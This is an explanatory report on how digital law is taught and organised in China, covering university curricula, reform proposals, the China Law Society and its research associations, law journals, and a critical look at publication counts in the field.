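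Safety risks from advanced AI, such as losing human control of a system or its use to build weapons, do not appear in the titles on Peking University's digital law list or in the descriptions of its four core courses. Nor do they appear in the course titles of Beijing Institute of Technology's law degree, Guangdong's nine main courses or the Shanghai Jiao Tong syllabus. The nearest match is a two-credit elective at Beijing Institute of Technology on the security risks of data technology. A teacher could still raise the subject in a general AI law course, and Peking University's frontier seminar would be an obvious place for it.

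Some academics close to these programmes have considered such risks. At the launch of the Peking University centre, the law professor Zhang Ping suggested that China consider setting up a national AI safety research institute. Ma Xiujun, who works on AI at the same university, warned that AI agents may come to outnumber people and proposed planning early how to regulate communication between them, Peking University Law School reported. The courses do not yet include these ideas as named topics.

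### Textbooks and laboratory teaching

Textbooks help a new field because they let teachers at different universities teach roughly the same thing. He Yuan published an early one in 2020, Ma Changshan and Hu Ming followed in 2022, and Peng Chengxin has produced a series. Song and Zhao still wrote in 2024 that such books were scarce.

Teaching materials still vary widely. Shanghai Jiao Tong's course uses case materials and research papers instead of a textbook. Staff at Guangdong have written their own textbook on information network law, but the six entries on the entrance examination reading list all cover legal theory or the established branches of law. One is a criminal law textbook that Liu Yanhong co-edited.

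Wang Xigen and Liu Jia want to change how digital law is taught. Their paper *On Constructing an Experimental Teaching System for Digital Jurisprudence Courses* (2024) proposes a system of experimental teaching, with law laboratories, to supplement traditional classes. They argue that digital law needs its own practical teaching because digital technology and legal education are merging. The laboratory hours at Beijing Institute of Technology are a small step in that direction. Experiments would be most useful for teaching what lectures teach poorly, such as how a sentencing tool's recommendation changes when students alter one fact in the case.

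### Criticism and proposed remedies

Legal Daily's public opinion centre (2026), in *积极探索人工智能时代法治人才培养路径*, collected complaints about legal education from teachers including Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, and Qu Maohui of Hunan University. They say courses favour traditional theory and leave little room for AI. They also say students get too few practical classes in legal AI, and that ethics training stays theoretical, partly because teachers know little about the ethics of AI.

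The course lists support the complaint about AI content, at least for the ordinary degree, where only two of 149.5 credits are compulsory AI content. The complaint about practice is too broad. Peking University's digital law students spend four to six months in an internship, and practitioners help teach the frontier seminar, but training with AI tools is not required. Beijing Institute of Technology requires law students to take one credit of professional ethics in their first semester and lists no separate course on AI ethics.

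Tang Ziyan and Shao Tingyu (2026) also complain in *构建数智时代法学人才培养新范式* that people trained in technology teach technology, people trained in law teach law, and nobody connects the two. In Peking University's digital law track, for example, none of the eleven teachers in the school's introduction lists a degree in computing. The closest is Wu Yuhao, a criminologist who spent most of 2021 as a research scientist at a big data institute in Shenzhen.

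Qu and colleagues propose that engineers and lawyers teach courses together, and that both general AI and AI law be compulsory from the start of a law degree. Peng Haiqing of Beijing Institute of Technology and Lu Wei of Nanjing Tech University want outside mentors from courts and technology companies, simulated systems for handling cases, and projects in which students assess the quality of AI tools for judges. Some universities founded an alliance in Guangzhou in June 2026 to organise such training jointly, as Zhu Wenting (2026) reported in *高校人工智能法律实训联盟在穗成立*. Sun Haoliang and colleagues suggest teaching ethics through moot courts, debates and special courses.

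Tang and Shao propose making computational law and legal data analysis compulsory, training existing teachers, and teaching ethics throughout the degree with cases on algorithmic discrimination and liability for AI. They also want universities to specialise. A finance university, for example, might concentrate on data compliance and financial regulation.

These proposals leave two problems open. New compulsory courses need space, but law students at Beijing Institute of Technology already take 22 compulsory law courses, and none of the reformers names one to drop. The reformers also haven't settled how technical a lawyer should be. Tang and Shao say the goal is to understand and question technology, which takes more than the ability to program. That seems right for most lawyers, but questioning a system that recommends criminal sentences requires some knowledge of how it learned from past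 cases and how to test it for errors. A course in regulation alone won't provide that, and 26 credits of computing would be excessive for a lawyer who will never build such a system. Joint teaching looks like the most practical remedy, because it doesn't depend on finding people who have mastered both subjects. It will only help if the engineer and the lawyer work through the same case together, because if they teach in alternate weeks, students will still have to connect the two subjects themselves.

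## The China Law Society, research associations and journals

The China Law Society (中国法学会) is the official national association of legal scholars and practitioners. It and the provincial societies and research associations linked to it provide many of the places where digital law scholars from different universities meet, publish and judge one another's work.

### The Society and the Party

Under its 2019 charter, the Society is a "people's organisation" led by the Communist Party. It is both an academic body and part of the "political-legal front", the Party's term for the courts, prosecutors, police and related institutions. It runs its own activities but must follow the Party leadership's political line. Its income comes from the state budget, membership fees and donations. Applicants for individual membership must have some legal knowledge or experience, hold to the correct political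 direction and resist "erroneous" views.

A national congress in January 2025 amended the charter and elected Chen Wenqing president and Wang Hongxiang executive vice-president, according to Shenzhen University's *Dean Xiong Wei Elected as Council Member* (2025). Chen also sits on the Politburo and heads the Party commission that oversees the political-legal institutions (China Daily, *Xi urges law societies to better play their role as bridges*, 2025). Xi Jinping wrote in a letter to the congress that law societies must uphold the Party's overall leadership (Xinhua, same headline, 2025).

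*What Changes Are in the 2025 China Law Society Charter?* (Lawtee Blog, 2025) compares the two versions of the charter and finds the article that defines the Society almost unchanged. The Society's new tasks include taking part in the reform of legal education and the development of textbooks. It could use this role to bring digital law into more law schools.

The Society can support a field through prizes, journals, conferences and research funding. It also supervises the national research associations, most of which cover one field each. These are non-profit bodies with voluntary members and their own legal personality, but they must get the Society's approval before they change their leaders, amend their charters, or hold important academic events and foreign exchanges. The Society's academic committee also assesses proposals for new national associations, so supporters of digital law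 can't found one on their own.

### The national association

The Society's Network and Information Law Research Association (网络与信息法学研究会) covers digital law at national level. Its founding date is unconfirmed, but it existed by October 2019, when Jinan University and Tencent organised its annual conference in Shenzhen. Nearly 300 people attended, according to Jinan University's *JNU, Tencent Hold 2019 Annual Conference of China Law Society* (2019). The association's president, Jiang Wei, is also deputy director of the Supreme People's Court's advisory committee and was a vice-president of the Society in 2024.

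The association's name is close to "network and information law", the closest entry to digital law in the official description of graduate disciplines. Its leaders also use the newer vocabulary. Jiang published an article on the categories of digital law in 2023, and the association's 2025 annual meeting was also the third Digital Rule of Law Conference, according to the programme posted by Sichuan University (2025).

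The Society's most recent confirmed statement on AI law dates from 25 July 2026, when it held a conference on global AI governance in Beijing. Liu Qiang (2026) reported the speeches in *2026人工智能全球治理会议在京举行*. Wang Hongxiang said AI develops quickly, has many uses and long chains of effects, and so creates new problems for traditional legal systems. Jiang wanted legal governance to become better at anticipating problems, adapting to them and coordinating responses. Jiang also asked participants to study liability for harm caused by AI and to look for ways for countries to recognise one another's AI safety standards. Liu Qiang reported no comment from either speaker on whether digital law is a discipline.

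Other associations work on digital subjects too. In late 2026 the Society's association for procuratorial studies, which studies the work of prosecutors, founded a committee on "digital prosecution". *中国法学会检察学研究会数字检察专业委员会成立* (Legal Daily, 2026) reports that the committee includes academics and officials from the Supreme People's Procuratorate and provincial prosecutors' offices. The Beijing prosecutors' office handles the committee's daily business. The committee will study how big data and AI change prosecutors' work, and it hopes to contribute to a Chinese theory of procuratorial studies. An established specialty can therefore take up digital questions itself instead of leaving them to a new specialty.

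### Provincial associations and the Jiangsu example

A provincial law society answers to the provincial Party committee and takes guidance from the national Society. Some provincial and city associations, unlike the national one, have "digital law" in their names. Shenzhen's dates from August 2024. Guangdong's association for information and communications law became the Digital Law Research Association in June 2026, with the provincial society's approval.

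China.com (2026), in *面向“十五五”的数字法学创新发展*, presented the Guangdong change as a move from regulating networks and communications to a much wider field that includes data, AI, courts and government. The page reads like a press release, so its description of a "new stage" deserves some caution, but its details are more useful. One of the new vice-presidents, Ba Jianwei, is a chief scientist at Huawei, and the team behind a legal AI product helped run the meeting. Participants discussed the legal risks of giving customers access to large models and the safety of frontier AI, a subject missing from the university course titles examined earlier.

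Several officers of Jiangsu's digital law association teach at Southeast University in Nanjing, including its president, Wang Lusheng, and its secretary-general, Feng Yuqing. One vice-president, Shan Yong, is from Nanjing University. The association's total membership is unconfirmed. It held its 2024 annual meeting in Nantong on 24 November, and the city's intermediate court helped organise the event. Judges, prosecutors and justice officials took part alongside academics, according to Southeast University's *The 2024 Annual Conference of the Digital Law Research Association of Jiangsu* (2025).

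The association received 545 papers for the meeting. Experts scored them anonymously and gave prizes to 70: ten first, 20 second and 40 third. Legal Daily's representative announced 20 further awards for practical projects.

Many of the talks described software already in use. For example, prosecutors in Kunshan had built a model that screens data for venues that illegally admit minors, then identifies those that regulators should have punished but hadn't. Other speakers discussed data portability and liability for harm caused by generative AI. Southeast University also released a legal language model that anyone can download.

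In 2024, Zhou Jiye, the president of the provincial law society, asked the association to keep a firm political direction and guard its "ideological position", to do research that helps Jiangsu with practical problems, and to improve its own organisation and training.

The association met again on 28 November 2026, in Nanjing. In *专家学者共商智能体时代的数字法治与知识产权*, Chen Bin (2026) called this a working meeting. It shared the event with an intellectual property forum and an alumni forum, so the attendance of more than 200 is a poor measure of the association's size. The theme was law in the age of AI agents. Southeast University also launched a model for discipline inspection. Ji Wei, a vice-president of the provincial society, repeated the three requests from 2024, again putting political direction first.

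This wording is routine. Two weeks earlier, a vice-president of the national Society had asked much the same of the association for legislation studies, as Legal Daily (2026) reported in *中国法学会立法学研究会第四次会员大会暨2026年学术年会在上海开幕*. The request therefore doesn't indicate that officials are especially worried about digital law. It still has force, because provincial associations work under supervisory rules modelled on the national ones. Its effect on research is harder to judge, but it probably matters little for a paper on data trading and more for one on state surveillance. Even so, a Suzhou prosecutor spoke at the 2024 meeting about legal limits on public video surveillance.

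### The computer scientists' branch

The China Computer Federation, the national association of computer scientists, has its own computational law branch, separate from the China Law Society. The branch held its fifth annual meeting in Hangzhou on 8 November 2026, on the theme of the "two-sidedness" of computational law research in the age of large models. Legal Daily reported in *CCF计算法学分会第五届学术年会* that attendees came from the Supreme People's Court, several lower courts, leading universities, and companies including Alibaba and Tencent. The newspaper's short account includes no request about political direction.

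Computational law is defined by its method, so it fits naturally under a computing association, which also gives it some independence from the law societies' views on which legal fields matter. But it often involves the same people as digital law. Zhejiang University's law school co-organised the Hangzhou meeting, and its dean, the digital law scholar Hu Ming, chaired the opening. At the meeting, a vice-president of the university described its work in building digital law as a discipline.

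Southeast University also belongs to both circles. In September 2019 its law school agreed with five other law schools to found a China Computing Law Development Alliance, according to the university's *Professor Liu Yanhong was invited to participate in the inauguration ceremony* (2019). Liu Yanhong, who published the critique of anti-intellectual AI law research that same year, attended the ceremony. The choice between the two names seems to matter much less at conferences than in essays about what to call the field.

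### Prizes, projects and journals

The Society gave Ma Changshan's book *迈向数字社会的法律* ("Towards the law of a digital society") a first prize in the fifth China Law Outstanding Achievement Awards, according to a 2023 magazine article that Sun cites. The prize shows that work on digital law can impress senior legal scholars, but not that they accept Ma's upgrade thesis.

The Society's academic committee reviews annual research plans and helps approve major projects and check their results, but it is unconfirmed whether any research funding has gone to digital law.

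The journals provide better evidence. The English edition of *China Legal Science*, the Society's flagship journal, carried 30 papers in its first five issues of 2024, and Sun counts 11 as directly about digital law. The Shanghai Law Society publishes *Oriental Law* (东方法学), where Sun is deputy editor. It also publishes a series of collected papers that has included translations of foreign research on digital law. For one issue in 2024, *Oriental Law* invited young scholars who had never published there to write on humanoid robots. The editors set the topics, which included whether a robot can be a legal subject and who is liable for the harm it does.

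The courts have their own journal, *Digital Rule of Law* (数字法治). The People's Court Press launched it in early 2023 under the supervision of the Supreme People's Court, as China Daily (2023) reported in *People's Court Press launches journal on digital rule of law*. One of the journal's editors commented on papers at the 2024 Jiangsu meeting, and its editorial office supported the computer scientists' meeting in 2026.

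### How many papers

Sun also gives the best available figures on the field's growth. In March 2025 Sun searched CNKI, China's main database of academic articles, for law papers in journals on the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index (CSSCI), which universities use to judge academic output. Sun counted a paper as digital law if it matched any of 13 subject terms: digital law, network, big data, large models, platform liability, blockchain, metaverse, artificial intelligence, deepfakes, autonomous driving, robots, algorithms and personal information.

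| Year | Matching papers | All CSSCI law papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 787 | 8,875 | 8.9% |
| 2018 | 1,063 | 7,920 | 13.4% |
| 2020 | 1,429 | 8,453 | 16.9% |
| 2022 | 1,924 | 8,526 | 22.6% |
| 2023 | 1,975 | 8,511 | 23.2% |
| 2024 | 1,935 | 8,285 | 23.4% |

Most of the growth came before the 2023 Opinions, so they can't have caused it. The number of matching papers fell slightly in 2024, and their share rose only because the total fell faster. The Opinions may still have had an effect later, since journals take time to publish.

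Sun writes that digital law now exceeds almost every established legal specialty in core journal papers, but the search can't support that comparison. The search term "network" picks up an article on online fraud by a criminal law scholar who has never used the term "digital law", and "personal information" picks up one on privacy by a civil law scholar. These papers also belong to older specialties, so the same paper can count both as digital law and as part of the specialty it is compared with. The figures measure how many legal scholars write about digital topics. To measure a discipline, Sun would need to know how many of those scholars use its concepts, cite its literature or think of themselves as working in it.

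The list of terms may also exaggerate the growth. It includes recent words such as "metaverse" and "large models" but not "internet" (互联网), a common word in Chinese legal writing around 2016. Adding it would probably turn up more papers from the early years, but the growth is large enough that some of it would surely remain.

### What is wrong with the papers

Sun is far less impressed by the quality of this work than by its quantity. Many papers follow a template, listing the risks of a new technology and then proposing responses. In the worst ones, the author takes the risks from debates about older technologies, or imagines them, and proposes responses that don't match. Sun also finds much repetition ("old wine in new bottles") and few original concepts. Most of the influential ideas are foreign, such as the American scholar Lawrence Lessig's "code is law", the argument that software regulates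 behaviour much as law does.

Sun thinks these papers give courts and regulators little practical help, and quotes another scholar's complaint that nobody has explained how to bring algorithm governance into a regulatory "sandbox", a controlled setting for testing new products. One reason is that the subject is difficult, since online conduct crosses borders and governments don't easily cooperate. Another is that most authors lack technical training, and some take their picture of the technology from science fiction. Song and Zhao report a similar criticism, that the field produces "academic bubbles" because it neglects basic legal theory.

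Sun blames incentives for much of this. Academics need publications, and a policy paper on a new technology takes less preparation than basic research because it can look adequate by simply summarising existing debates. Editors want citations, so they favour fashionable subjects and sweeping arguments over careful answers to small questions. Authors and editors mainly need the approval of other legal academics, and they lose little if judges can't use the work.

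These criticisms are more credible than the praise because Sun, as an editor, has an interest in presenting the journals as leaders of a growing field. But they are still impressions, since Sun doesn't sample the papers, estimate how many are poor, or show that they are worse than papers on other fashionable legal subjects.

Sun wants editors to reject repetitive work and publish papers that start from a narrow problem and build towards general principles. Sun also wants them to choose reviewers who know the particular subject, ideally with technical training too, and to check that authors have really answered the reviews. Other recommendations include special issues and columns for young scholars, more translation, and keeping space for traditional legal research so that journals don't treat everything as digital law. Sun would still make room for exploratory papers, because technology can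 quickly make a fanciful question practical.

Using reviewers with technical training looks like the most useful of these changes, since they could notice when an author misunderstands how a system works. Special issues could easily make the fashion worse. The harder problem is that Sun asks editors to care less about citations while rankings still reward them, so a journal that follows this advice alone may fall behind its competitors.
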